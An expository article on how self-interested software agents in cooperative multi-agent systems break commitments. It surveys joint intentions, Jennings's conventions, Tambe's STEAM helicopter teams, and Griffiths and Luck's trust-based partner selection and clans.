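# Relying on the commitments of self-interested agents in cooperative multi-agent systems

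## How an agent's freedom to change its mind breaks a shared plan

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that work in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Each program, called an agent, perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without step-by-step direction from a person or another program. Researchers have designed such systems for air traffic control and electricity networks, and in recent years for trading and commerce between agents that run on large language models. Much of this work depends on cooperative plans, which include steps that other agents must perform. Two robots follow such a plan when they carry a table together, as do a buyer's program and a seller's program when they agree on a price, a payment and a delivery.

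A cooperative plan works only if the partners still want to take part when their turn comes, and agents that act on their own motives may not. An agent can agree to a plan for good reasons, lose those reasons halfway through and stop, while its partners keep following the plan. Designers have looked for ways to prevent this without removing the independence that makes the agents useful.

### Agents and their commitments

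*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gave the definition of an agent that most researchers came to accept. Under this definition, an agent controls its own actions and internal state (autonomy), communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Of these properties, autonomy is the one that can break a shared plan. Work on cooperation often uses the term in a stronger sense that covers an agent's goals as well as its actions, so an autonomous agent can refuse a request for help.

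A self-interested agent pursues its own goals, or its owner's, and helps others only when doing so serves those goals. This does not imply malice. For example, a scheduling program that protects its owner's free afternoons is self-interested, as most owners would want.

Many agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which beliefs, desires and intentions are ordinary parts of a program. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains them using an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The program has to work out when each aircraft will arrive, put the aircraft in order, send instructions to the pilots and check that they comply. It gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so it must keep a running record of the likely state of the world. This record is its beliefs, and it can be a simple database. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing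 one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway, which may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it has chosen for now.

Rao and Georgeff argue that a program should store its chosen course of action as an intention, keep to it, and reconsider only when something significant happens. Recalculating the best action at every step takes time, and the wind may change again before the calculation ends. But a program that always runs its plan to completion will keep following it even after the reason for it has gone.

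Designers choose how readily an agent reconsiders its commitments. A "blindly committed" agent ignores any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment. A "single-minded" agent drops a commitment that conflicts with a new belief, such as the belief that the runway has closed. An "open-minded" agent also drops commitments that conflict with new desires, so it can abandon a plan that is still feasible because it no longer wants the result.

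An intention of this kind concerns one agent's own conduct. A commitment between agents is a pledge to carry out a course of action, on which others may base their own plans. Jennings argued in *Commitments and conventions* that all coordination can be reduced to such pledges and conventions, which are rules for when an agent may reconsider or drop a commitment and whom it must tell. Coordination would be easy if every agent knew what every other agent was doing and would do next, and had unlimited computing power, but no system of reasonable size can carry that much information. Pledges require less information because they let one agent predict another without watching it. The agent that pledges an action is the debtor, and the agent counting on it is the creditor. A debtor defaults when it chooses not to do what it pledged.

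### The benevolent-agent assumption

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the field that first studied groups of agents, mostly did not worry about agents defaulting on their commitments. They assumed that all agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, so each one would share information and do tasks on request. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this the benevolent agent assumption. Under it, the remaining problems are mostly about efficiency, such as how to divide a job or how to keep agents from interfering with each other when they share a resource.

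Rosenschein and Genesereth rejected the assumption that agents' goals don't conflict, because agents in the real world have separate desires and often separate owners. In one of their examples, an automated secretary has to agree on a schedule with another automated secretary while representing what its own owner wants. In another, an autonomous military vehicle meets a vehicle from an allied army with different goals, or one from the enemy, where both sides might still gain by avoiding combat for the moment. The conflict in these cases is partial, so a deal is possible. Agents with a common purpose can also conflict. For example, robots building a space station together can get in each other's way when fuel runs low or objects drift off.

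The paper replaces benevolence with a procedure for making deals. Each agent lists the joint outcomes that it would accept. The deal is the overlap between the lists, and a fair arbiter picks one outcome if several remain. In the model, the agents must then carry out their parts. The model no longer assumes that agents want to help one another, but it still assumes that their promises hold. For agents that nobody can compel, this is nearly as strong an assumption as benevolence.

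### How the failure unfolds

Griffiths's doctoral thesis, *Motivated Cooperation in Autonomous Agents* (University of Warwick, 2000), describes what happens when agents don't keep their promises. Its agents have motivations, which are high-level desires that produce goals and grow stronger or weaker with circumstances. An agent agrees to help because helping serves its motivations at that moment. If those motivations change and it no longer has a reason to help, it stops. Its partners may not know this, so they continue with their own steps until one of them reaches a step that depends on something the departed agent should have done, and that step fails. The group must then find another way to reach the goal or give up, and either way it loses some of the time and effort its members have already put into the plan.

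Griffiths's warehouse example shows how ordinary this can be. Four robots move boxes from a delivery area into storage rooms, and three of them can move a large box only with a partner. A "tidiness" motivation produces the goal of storing a box when one arrives, and a "vitality" motivation that of recharging when power falls below a threshold.

Suppose two robots agree to move a large box. One crosses the warehouse to the box, but the other has meanwhile dropped below its power threshold and gone to recharge. The second robot is working as designed, but the first is now beside a box it cannot lift alone. A message would have saved it the trip, and Griffiths requires an agent that loses its motive to inform its partners, but the box would still be in the delivery area.

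Small chances of default add up quickly. Take a plan that needs five contributors, and let each keep its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The plan succeeds only if all five do:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A plan that relies on five agents, each 90% dependable, fails about 41% of the time. With ten such agents, it fails about 65% of the time. For the five-agent plan to succeed 90% of the time, each agent would have to keep its commitment about 98% of the time.

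The plan's chance of success depends on whether the agents default independently. If the same event swayed all five at once, the plan could succeed as often as 90% of the time; if no two ever defaulted on the same occasion, it would succeed 50% of the time. The amount of wasted effort depends on when an agent defaults. When the five act one after another, roughly 7% of all attempts fail only at the last step, after four agents have done their work.

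Even 59% overstates the plan's chance of success, because it counts only the agents that have already agreed to take part. Griffiths and Luck point out in *Cooperative Plan Selection Through Trust* that the planning agent must also find partners with the right abilities and get them to agree, and it may fail at either step.

### Four causes of a broken commitment

Commitments break for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Whatever the reason, the creditor sees only that the promised step did not happen.

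The robot left to recharge because power had come to matter more to it than tidiness. It could still lift its end of the box, and nobody had made it a better offer. Jennings and Griffiths both include such a change in motive in their conventions as a ground for reconsidering a commitment, separate from the discovery that the goal is out of reach.

An outside offer leaves the agent's motives unchanged but serves them better than the plan does. A haulage agent, for example, still wants income when a second customer offers double for the same truck. Griffiths does not separate this from changed motives, describing an agent whose desires shift and which drops out "in favour of some other activity". The distinction matters because an offer usually has a price, so a designer can set a penalty against it, whereas nobody outside the agent can easily see how far a motive has faded.

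Inability means that an agent still wants to perform but cannot, for example because its battery is flat, its gripper has broken, or the box has already left the building. Strictly, this is not a default, because the agent did not choose it. Incentives such as fines have little effect on inability, although the prospect of a fine may persuade an owner to buy a better battery.

The remaining cause is that the two sides read the promise differently. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, showed that this can happen even to well-designed, well-behaved agents. In their example, a seller, Bookie, offers a buyer, Alice, a book for $12. Bookie hears nothing and repeats the offer, which crosses Alice's rejection in transit. Bookie sees the rejection last and concludes that no offer stands, while Alice sees the repeated offer last and concludes that Bookie is still bound.

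In a more serious case, Bookie cancels the offer while Alice's payment is in transit. Alice believes she has paid and Bookie owes her a book, but Bookie believes she paid too late. Agents can also interpret the same message in incompatible ways, even when they see all the messages in the same order.

Chopra and Singh found no fundamental reason to favour the buyer's view over the seller's when the buyer's payment and the seller's cancellation cross in transit, so the parties have to agree beforehand which takes priority. A rule that an agent must warn its partners before dropping a commitment does not help here, because the seller does not believe it has a commitment to drop.

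### Why designers do not simply remove autonomy

Forcing agents to do what they agreed to do would prevent failures caused by changed motives and outside offers, but not those caused by flat batteries and crossed messages.

It would also remove the autonomy that the system needs. Griffiths argues that an agent in an unpredictable environment must be able to recognise when a goal has become pointless, change course, and generate new goals that suit the situation. Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent can do none of this while its commitment lasts. An air traffic program of that kind would keep to its landing sequence even after the wind had changed. A warehouse robot that could never put a box down to recharge would eventually run out of power while holding one.

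Jennings judged it impractical for most realistic applications to have a central controller make the decisions. Keeping even one agent informed of everything would take more bandwidth than is available, the controller would become a bottleneck, and its failure would disable all the other agents.

Separate ownership is another reason for agents to be autonomous, and in some systems it matters more than any design decision. An automated secretary that had to accept every request from other people's secretaries would be useless to the person who bought it. Agents that belong to rival firms or allied armies have no common superior to give them orders.

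### When defecting pays from the start

The agents discussed so far meant to keep their agreements when they made them. Self-interest creates a further difficulty even when no agent changes its mind. Game theorists study this difficulty through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the first agent's listed first.

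| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first agent therefore gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the second does, and the same reasoning holds for the second agent. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, is called a social dilemma.

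Unless something outside the game penalizes breaking it, a promise made beforehand is cheap talk, which means it binds nobody and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Rosenschein and Genesereth write that communication makes the dilemma disappear, but this holds only because the deals in their model are binding.

Language models play this game as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four social dilemmas, including this one. In the one-shot versions, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it was a reasoning model. These games had no mechanism to support cooperation, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show what effect a promise would have.

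Designers have tried five ways of making agents dependable while leaving them free. The first builds commitment into the agent through joint intentions, which oblige it to tell its partners before it abandons a shared goal. The second leaves motives alone and has each agent choose its partners by trust, its estimate of how likely they are to fulfil their commitments. The third, decommitment, lets an agent drop a commitment by paying a penalty that both sides agreed in advance. The fourth makes obligations public, so that an agent may still break a commitment, but everyone can see who owed what to whom and can hold the debtor to account. The fifth, binding agreements, goes furthest. It uses either contracts, in which an outside authority enforces terms such as payments that depend on conduct, or mediators, third parties that decide and act for the agents by a published rule.

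## Building joint commitment into the agent

In the first approach, an agent makes a promise that it can nearly always keep. For example, a robot can promise either to carry its end of a box or to tell its partner that it has stopped, whether because its battery failed, somebody took the box away, or it changed its mind. It cannot promise to carry the box whatever happens, because some of these events are outside its control.

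Jennings argues in *Commitments and conventions* that when a goal succeeds only if every member completes its part, an agent has a reason to start only if it believes the others will do their share, or at least try to tell it if they stop.

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque illustrated the idea by comparing ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs, but they have no common goal, and a driver who turns off owes the others no explanation. In a convoy the drivers share a goal, and one who turns off without telling the others may leave them waiting at the roadside.

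### Persistent goals, alone and together

Cohen and Levesque first defined commitment for a single agent. As Jennings restates the definition, agent *a* has a persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to a motivation *q*, when three conditions hold:

1. Bel(*a*, ¬*p*)
2. Goal(*a*, ◇*p*)
3. Goal(*a*, ◇*p*) until [Bel(*a*, *p*) ∨ Bel(*a*, □¬*p*) ∨ Bel(*a*, ¬*q*)]

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or"; ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some time, and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. In words, the agent believes it has not yet achieved the goal and wants to achieve it. It keeps this goal until it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. The goal is pointless if *q*, the agent's reason for having it, no longer holds.

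Two agents who each have such a goal are still not a team. One robot may discover that the box has gone, drop its goal exactly as the definition allows, and leave the other robot waiting. Cohen and Levesque, working with Nunes, therefore defined a joint persistent goal, which Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), writes as JPG(Θ, *p*, *q*) for a team Θ. Let MB stand for mutual belief: every member believes something, believes that every member believes it, and so on without end. The joint goal exists when:

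1. MB(¬*p*)
2. MB(every member has the goal ◇*p*)
3. MB[MB(every member holds *p* as a weak goal) until (MB(*p*) ∨ MB(□¬*p*) ∨ MB(¬*q*))]

The weak goal in the third condition carries the duty to inform. A member μ holds *p* as a weak goal if one of two things is true of it:

- Bel(μ, ¬*p*) ∧ Goal(μ, ◇*p*), where ∧ means "and", so μ is still pursuing *p* in the ordinary way; or
- Bel(μ, *x*) ∧ Goal(μ, ◇MB(*x*)), where *x* is its discovery that *p* is achieved, impossible or pointless, so μ has stopped pursuing *p* but is trying to make the whole team aware of *x*.

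A partner may have just learned of a reason to stop working on *p*, so members can assume only that each partner is either working on *p* or trying to tell them why not. The commitment ends only when that reason has become mutual belief, so a private discovery does not release anyone.

Jennings notes that agents cannot reach mutual belief when messages may be lost or take an uncertain time to arrive, the problem that Chopra and Singh's buyer and seller ran into. Real networks have this problem, so designers have to settle for an approximation of mutual belief.

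### Jennings's conventions

Jennings objected that Cohen and Levesque had built the rules for dropping a commitment into the definition of commitment. Their definition cannot describe an agent that pursues a goal fanatically, because it requires an agent to drop a goal it believes impossible. He proposed defining a commitment as a pledge and putting the rules for dropping it in a separate convention. The pledge then means the same thing in every system, and a designer who wants different behaviour changes only the convention.

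To support his claim that all coordination reduces to these two parts, he redescribed methods that mention neither. For example, an agent that takes on the role of diagnosing high-voltage faults has in effect pledged to do that work, and other agents plan around it. In partial global planning, agents exchange outlines of their plans and report only significant departures from them. This is in effect an unwritten convention. The redescriptions show that the vocabulary is general, but they don't give an agent a reason to keep its pledge.

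His convention for teams, joint responsibility, has the following rules, in shortened wording. The first two come from a basic convention that he considers the minimum for any joint commitment.

1. If your commitment to the shared objective or to the present team changes, inform every other member.
2. If another member's commitment changes, work out whether the joint commitment is still viable.
3. If the team has met the objective, can never meet it or no longer has a motive for it, drop both the objective and the plan.
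4. If the plan will not produce the result, cannot go ahead or has gone wrong, drop the plan only.
5. If the same agents can make a new plan, make it and commit to it jointly.
6. If only a different team can make a new plan, leave the present team and commit to the new one.
7. If nobody can make a new plan, drop the objective.

Jennings tried the convention on an electricity management scenario from a working network in northern Spain, in which three agents cooperate to find a fault. A monitoring agent reads the messages from the network, a blackout agent works out which part has lost power, and a diagnosis agent identifies the faulty component, which neither of the others can do. The joint goal *p* is to identify the faulty component, and the motivation *q* is that a fault exists.

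Suppose the diagnosis becomes impossible at cycle 30 because too much data is missing. The diagnosis agent finds this out only when it finishes its current analysis, say at cycle 50. It now believes □¬*p*, so it stops work under rule 3 and informs the others under rule 1. Until they know, it still holds *p* as a weak goal, under the second clause of the definition of a weak goal. The monitoring agent receives the message one cycle later, at cycle 51, and stops too. The blackout agent finished its short task long before. The diagnosis agent has wasted 20 cycles and the monitoring agent 21.

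Without the message, the monitoring agent would never stop, because it waits for a completed diagnosis before ending its work. Jennings had to add an 80-cycle time-out to his simulation for cases like this.

### The electricity experiments

Jennings first built a system called GRATE, whose agents cooperated well until something unexpected happened. Then they kept working on goals that another agent knew were obsolete, or waited for the results of tasks that another agent had abandoned. He added joint responsibility to make GRATE\*. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) compares three ways of organising the same three agents.

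The responsible team followed the convention. The selfish team formed joint intentions and planned together in the same way, but a member that discovered a problem stopped work without telling the others. In the implicit team, agents made no joint plan. They sent one another information that they thought useful and acted on what they received.

Jennings measured wasted effort as the number of cycles between the event that ruined the joint task and the moment an agent stopped working on it. The full task lasted 68 cycles. He varied the chance of a problem from 0 to 100%, spread the problems evenly over the task's duration and over the different causes, and averaged 100 runs at each setting. The selfish team wasted the most effort. The responsible team wasted much less than the others, and its waste stayed fairly small even when a problem was certain.

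The individual cases explain the order. When the monitoring agent found that a fault had only been transient, the implicit team did as well as the responsible one, because its agents reported changes in the state of the network anyway. When the diagnosis agent found that it could not reach an answer, the implicit team did no better than the selfish one, because nothing prompted the agent to report on its own progress.

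Another test by Jennings came closer to tempting agents to neglect their commitments. It gave them extra tasks during the joint work, some with a higher priority, so an agent might put off what it had promised. Responsible agents announced the delay, and their partners did other work in the meantime. Agents in the implicit team sat idle, waiting for the delayed results. But the distracted agent always returned to the joint task, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent abandons its commitment.

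Joint responsibility required extra messages, which delayed the start of work. With a delay of one cycle per message, the responsible team began at cycle 19, whereas the first agent in the implicit team began at cycle 7 and the other two began as soon as its message reached them. With a delay of 15 cycles per message, the responsible team began at cycle 131. It had to assemble a group and agree on a plan each time, which the implicit team's designer had settled in advance. Jennings reports in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* that the extra computation was negligible, so the protocol suits long tasks on fast networks better than urgent tasks on slow ones.

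The measure also favours the responsible team because it counts cycles spent on pointless diagnosis and monitoring but not the effort of telling others to stop, which a selfish agent avoids.

### From helicopter teams to STEAM

Tambe turned to joint intentions after a series of failures. His group at the University of Southern California had built pilot agents that flew simulated attack helicopters in military training exercises. The programmers had written a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. This worked for two or three helicopters, but as the teams grew and the missions became more complicated, demonstrations in 1995 and 1996 went wrong in ways nobody had foreseen.

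Tambe lists nine failures. In one, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot agent processed its orders before the others did and set off by itself. Another destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not report it, so the company planned a needless detour. The programmers could patch each failure after seeing it, but then another would appear.

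STEAM ("a Shell for TEAMwork") replaced the patches with general rules built on joint persistent goals. Before a team begins a joint step, its leader broadcasts a request and every member confirms. If a member learns that the step is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, it must make sure the whole team believes this too before the step can end. So a pilot that sees tanks on the route warns the company of their position, when otherwise it might have just swerved away on its own.

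STEAM also records how each step depends on its members' roles. Some steps need every role, some need only one, and some roles depend on another role. If a helicopter crashes, the others can work out whether the step is still possible. If it isn't, they can look for another member with the right abilities and no critical duty elsewhere to take over.

Telling everybody everything would swamp the team, so an agent first compares costs. Let *B* be the team's benefit from ending a step, *C*c the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't already know the news, and *C*mt the cost to the team if they don't. Sending the message is worth *B* − *C*c and silence is worth *B* − τ*C*mt, so the agent sends it only if

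τ*C*mt > *C*c

Pilots flying in clear weather don't announce each waypoint, because their teammates can see it and missing it would do little harm. They do report tanks, because a teammate that missed them could be in serious trouble.

The new rules dealt with all nine failures, though they did not always save the mission. When the only scout crashed, the company now recognised that it could not continue and returned to base. Tambe does not report how often the old and new teams failed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The evidence that STEAM's rules can be reused is stronger. A second helicopter simulation, with up to 16 agents escorting and carrying troops, used all 283 rules unchanged, and a simulated football team used 110.

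Tambe also compared STEAM with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless one that hardly ever did. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM, and in the attack missions it could not run in real time with more than six agents. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. It completed a transport mission with only one or two messages, but went wrong when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late.

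### Agents that were not built to obey

Both systems work because their agents inform the team without considering whether doing so benefits them. Jennings argued in his thesis that an agent has nothing more to gain from a joint task once it discovers that the task is hopeless. Sending a message would use resources the agent could put towards something else, so it is irrational from the agent's own point of view. He concluded that cooperation needs "team rationality", and that self-interest is not enough even when agents expect to meet again.

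Tambe's formula makes the same assumption, since its costs and benefits are the team's. For a self-interested agent, *C*mt would have to be the agent's own loss from the confusion. Once the agent has left the plan and expects no further dealings with its partners, that loss is zero. The condition becomes 0 > *C*c, which is never true, so the agent always leaves without telling them. Jennings's selfish team behaved this way.

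A self-interested agent can also misuse the exits from a joint commitment. Each exit depends on what a member privately believes, which its partners often cannot check. In the electricity network, only the diagnosis agent could tell that the data were insufficient. If an agent from another owner were in the same position and had better work elsewhere, it could falsely announce that the goal was impossible and still appear to have followed every rule.

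### When the reason goes but the goal remains

The warehouse robot in Griffiths's example needs a different ground for dropping its commitment, because the box can still go into storage but the robot now gives recharging a higher priority. Only the clause tied to *q* could release it, and whether it does depends on what the designer puts into that clause.

If *q* is a fact about the world, such as "there is a fault in the network", the whole team has a reason to stop when *q* is no longer true, and the member that notices only has to tell the others. In Jennings's experiments with GRATE\*, agents lost their motivation only when the fault turned out to be transient. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when one agent loses interest while its partners still want the result.

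With a *q* of that kind, the robot cannot legitimately drop the goal. The definition requires it to keep wanting the box in storage until the whole team believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, and none of these is true. But the definition cannot make the robot keep wanting this. If the robot's goals come from its motivations, it will stop wanting the result anyway, and the joint persistent goal will no longer exist.

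A designer can instead write the private motive into the clause, so that *q* becomes "storing boxes matters more to this robot than recharging". The robot may then leave honestly when its interest ends, as long as it tells its partner, so the partner can rely on the commitment only while that interest lasts. Griffiths's own conventions for motivated agents work this way.

The value of the warning depends on whether another robot is available. Under rule 6 the remaining robot could form a new team with another partner, and STEAM would search for a substitute automatically. In a large warehouse this may take only a few minutes. If no other robot can help, the box stays where it is. How far an exit clause should allow for private motives is part of the wider question of how firm a commitment should be, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

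### Teams with a single designer

Defenders of joint intentions can answer that many teams never face the problem of a disobedient agent. One company may own every agent in its control room, and one group programmed all of Tambe's pilots. Jennings points out that a designer may require a whole community to use the same convention in all its dealings. The same owner then supplies the resources for each message and benefits from the effort it saves, so the conflict between individual and team disappears. The case for joint intentions is strong for such teams because a few hundred rules, written once, replace a growing number of special plans and handle failures that nobody predicted.

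Building joint commitment into agents works by giving up some of their autonomy. In the theory, a joint goal requires every member's consent. But in STEAM, a subordinate that disagrees with its leader adopts the leader's choice, because Tambe left negotiation for later work. His pilot agents can decide how to fly and when to warn the others, but they can't decide whether to take part.

Agents with separate owners keep that choice. In *Commitments and conventions*, an agent that needs a result from another may propose a convention along with its request. The other agent accepts or declines according to its preferences and their relative authority, and the two negotiate if they disagree. Even after it accepts, the scheme does not force it to follow the convention. The first open question Jennings listed at the end of the paper was how to force agents to honour their commitments or stick to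 their conventions.

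## Leaving motives free and choosing partners by trust

Griffiths and Luck do not try to force agents to honour their commitments. Griffiths argues in his thesis that nobody can guarantee what an autonomous agent will do, so an agent that needs help should treat a broken commitment as a risk. It estimates this risk before choosing a plan, and favours plans and partners that keep the risk low.

### How motives become goals

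Griffiths and Luck (2003), in *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust*, write a motivation as a tuple of six parts:

(*m*, *i*, *t*, *f*i, *f*g, *f*m)

Here *m* is the motivation's name, *i* its current intensity and *t* a threshold. The function *f*i updates the intensity when the agent's beliefs change. When the intensity passes the threshold, *f*g generates goals. The mitigation function *f*m gives a goal's motivational value, which is the amount by which achieving the goal would lower the intensity. In a warehouse robot's "vitality" motivation, for example, *f*i raises the intensity as the battery runs down, *f*g produces the goal of recharging, and *f*m lowers the intensity once the battery is full.

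The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Perceive the surroundings and update beliefs.
2. Apply *f*i to every motivation.
3. Apply *f*g to every motivation to generate new goals.
4. Choose a plan for the new goal with the highest motivational value and adopt it as an intention.
5. Carry out the next step of whichever intention now has the highest motivational value.
6. After completing an intention, apply *f*m to lower the intensities.
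7. Start again.

A shared plan can stall at step 5. The robot re-ranks its intentions on every pass, so recharging can take priority over a half-finished job. In the thesis, an agent drops a goal for lack of motive only when achieving it would not reduce any motivation with an intensity above zero. A robot on its charger may still have a weak motivation for tidiness, in which case it has only postponed the goal. Griffiths requires an agent to warn its partners when a goal has lost its value. Read strictly, this duty does not cover postponement, so the partner may wait beside the box without being told.

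The 2003 model fixes the set of motivations and lets only their intensities change. A robot's motivation to keep things tidy can strengthen or weaken from hour to hour, but the robot cannot gain a motivation for fire safety that its designer left out. In practice, owners change the set when they give a robot a new job or sell it to another firm. Griffiths and Luck do allow for slow drift within the fixed set, as in a personal assistant program whose priorities vary by the hour, stay much the same from day to day, and shift over a longer period as its user's interests change.

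### Putting a number on the risk

The model stores one agent's trust in another as a number between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (blind trust), following a formalism by Stephen Marsh. An optimistic agent gives strangers a high default value, and a pessimistic agent gives them a low one. The value rises after a successful interaction and falls after a failure, and pessimists lower it more sharply.

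Marsh also proposed keeping separate trust values for different situations, since an agent may be good at finding product information and bad at judging value for money. Griffiths and Luck used a single general value in their early work because it required less computation. Separate values for each task also require an agent to know which task caused a failure, and it often cannot tell.

The basic rule is that risk is the inverse of trust, 1/*T*. Often several agents can perform an action, and the planner asks the most trusted one first, then the next if that one declines. Griffiths numbers the candidates from most to least trusted and defines the risk of the action as:

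*R* = 1 / (*T*₁/1 + *T*₂/2 + … + *T*n/*n*)

He arrived at this formula after rejecting two simpler ones. The table applies all three to a pair of candidates with trust values of 0.6 and 0.3.

| Method | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the most trusted candidate | 1 / 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Count all candidates equally | 1 / (0.6 + 0.3) | 1.11 |
| Divide each trust value by the candidate's position | 1 / (0.6 + 0.15) | 1.33 |

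Dividing by position gives a result between counting only the best candidate and counting both equally. The weaker candidate adds something because the best one may refuse, but it adds less because the planner will approach it only after a refusal.

This formula combines two dangers that a planner might prefer to keep separate. Adding a second candidate lowers the risk from 1.67 to 1.33 because it is less likely that everybody will refuse, but the first candidate is still just as likely to accept and then default.

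If an action needs both agents at once, such as lifting a large box, Griffiths multiplies their trust values. The pair has a joint trust of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the risk is 1/0.18, or about 5.56. Needing both agents therefore raises the risk steeply, even though having a choice between two lowers it.

The risk of a whole plan, which Griffiths calls its cooperative rating *C*, is the sum of the risks of its steps:

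*C* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*m

The planner also gives the plan a standard rating *S* for ordinary costs, such as the number of actions or the time they take. It then combines the two:

*Q* = (*w*s × *S*) + (*w*c × *C*)

A lower *Q* is better, and the weights *w*s and *w*c set how much cost and risk count. Suppose an agent can do a job alone at a cost of 9, or at a cost of 7 with help from one of the two candidates above. With both weights at 1, the plan with help scores 7 + 1.33 = 8.33, so the agent chooses it. Doubling the weight on risk raises that score to 9.67, and the agent works alone. Griffiths and Luck designed the method for this choice because earlier models mostly covered agents that had no alternative to cooperating.

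### A robot loses a job

In one warehouse case in the thesis, a fall in trust changes the plan. Agent 1 wants to store a large box. It can ask Agent 3, the only robot that can lift such a box alone, or use a plan in which two robots lift it together.

Both plans contain subgoals whose details the agent will settle later, so it cannot know exactly which actions it will need. It therefore calculates two versions of *Q* for each plan, one that assumes the best available way of filling in each subgoal and one that averages over all the ways.

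| Plan | Agent 3's trust value | Best case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 lifts alone | 0.52 | 13.85 | 21.96 |
| Two robots lift | 0.52 | 23.82 | 23.82 |
| Agent 3 lifts alone | 0.1 | 30.00 | 38.83 |
| Two robots lift | 0.1 | 33.53 | 33.53 |

The agent compares the plans by their best cases or their averages, whichever differ more. With trust at 0.52, the best cases differ by 9.97 and the averages by 1.86, so the agent uses the best case and picks Agent 3. With trust at 0.1, the averages differ by 5.30 and the best cases by 3.53, so it uses the average and picks the two-robot plan. If it had used only the best case, it would still have picked Agent 3, despite having almost no trust in it.

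Agents calculate these ratings beforehand and update them when idle, because calculating them during a task takes too long. Griffiths acknowledges that an agent may therefore keep choosing plans that rely on a partner it no longer trusts.

### From a chosen plan to a commitment

Once an agent has selected a plan, it has to recruit other agents. In *Annotating Cooperative Plans with Trusted Agents*, Griffiths, Luck and d'Inverno describe how it marks each step of the plan with the agents it will ask. It considers only agents with the right abilities and a trust value above a minimum. The minimum is lower when the goal is important, on the reasoning that trying and failing may then be better than not trying.

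Under minimal annotation, the planner names one agent for each step. Under redundant annotation, it names several and keeps the most trusted of those that accept. This protects against refusals, but the agents the planner turns away have held time free for nothing and will trust it less. Griffiths and colleagues therefore use redundant annotation only for goals above a set level of importance.

The planner must also decide how much to tell the agents it asks for help. It can send only the actions it wants from them, add the goal, or send the whole plan. Including the goal usually helps, since the other agent may value the result even if the task is dull. But if the planner believes that the goal has no value or negative value to the other agent, it has a reason to conceal the goal and may ask for the action alone, even though the model is built on trust. The paper's example is someone who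 enjoys driving but would refuse to drive a getaway car if told about the robbery.

An agent that receives a request first checks whether it trusts the sender, because this check takes the least computation. It then checks whether helping has motivational value, and finally whether the request conflicts with its existing intentions. If there is a conflict, it keeps whichever has the higher motivational value. The recruiting procedure can therefore cause defaults. For example, a robot that has promised to help with one box may abandon it for a more valuable request from someone else.

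Between the request and the final agreement, each side holds a nominal commitment, a promise to tell the other if it changes its mind. When enough agents have accepted, the planner sends a confirmation and the nominal commitments become a full commitment to the plan. An agent that hears nothing before a time limit drops its nominal commitment and lowers its trust in the planner.

In the warehouse example, Agent 1 needs help lifting a box and asks Agent 4, the agent it trusts most (0.55). Agent 4 trusts Agent 1 at 0.96, and its own tidiness motivation is already high because it has seen the box. It accepts, Agent 1 confirms, and both are committed. During the group action that follows, each agent tells the next when its step is complete. When the plan succeeds or fails, the members dissolve the commitment and update their trust in one another.

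The planner can also choose when to recruit partners. It normally asks for commitments as soon as it selects a plan. If its surroundings are changing quickly or the plan's risk is high, it waits until it reaches the step that needs help. It measures the pace of change by counting how many of its own beliefs change in each cycle. Waiting leaves less time for circumstances to change after a partner commits, but the planner may do its own share of the work and then find that nobody will help.

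### Clans

Agents that would benefit from helping each other may still refuse, because their motives peak at different times. A robot that cares about tidiness in the morning turns down a neighbour that cares about it in the afternoon, and the neighbour later turns down the robot. Griffiths and Luck proposed to deal with this through clans, which are groups of agents that trust one another and have similar motives over the medium term.

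An agent tries to form a clan if it is missing chances to cooperate, spends too much effort searching for partners, knows too little about other agents, or sees too many joint plans fail. It invites the agents it trusts most and tells them which goals it pursues most often, so they can judge whether membership would be useful. This reveals private information, which Griffiths and Luck accept because it gives others a reason to join.

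Clan members help each other because every agent in the model has an extra motivation called kinship, which it satisfies by assisting fellow members. An agent weighs kinship when deciding whether to help and whether to drop a commitment. Griffiths and Luck argue that this does not undermine self-interest, because agents join clans for selfish reasons, kinship is only one motive among several, and it stands in for a calculation of future benefits that would be too complex to carry out.

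The answer is reasonable for agents from one designer. But the designer gives every agent the kinship motivation, so clans partly return to building commitment into the agent. A rival firm could enter an agent that lacks this motivation, and that agent would collect help and give little back. Griffiths concedes in *Supporting Cooperation Through Clans* (2003) that a member cannot tell whether it gets anything in return for its kinship. To protect itself, a member follows a rule for leaving the clan, based on how often its dealings with clan members succeed and fail compared with its other dealings.

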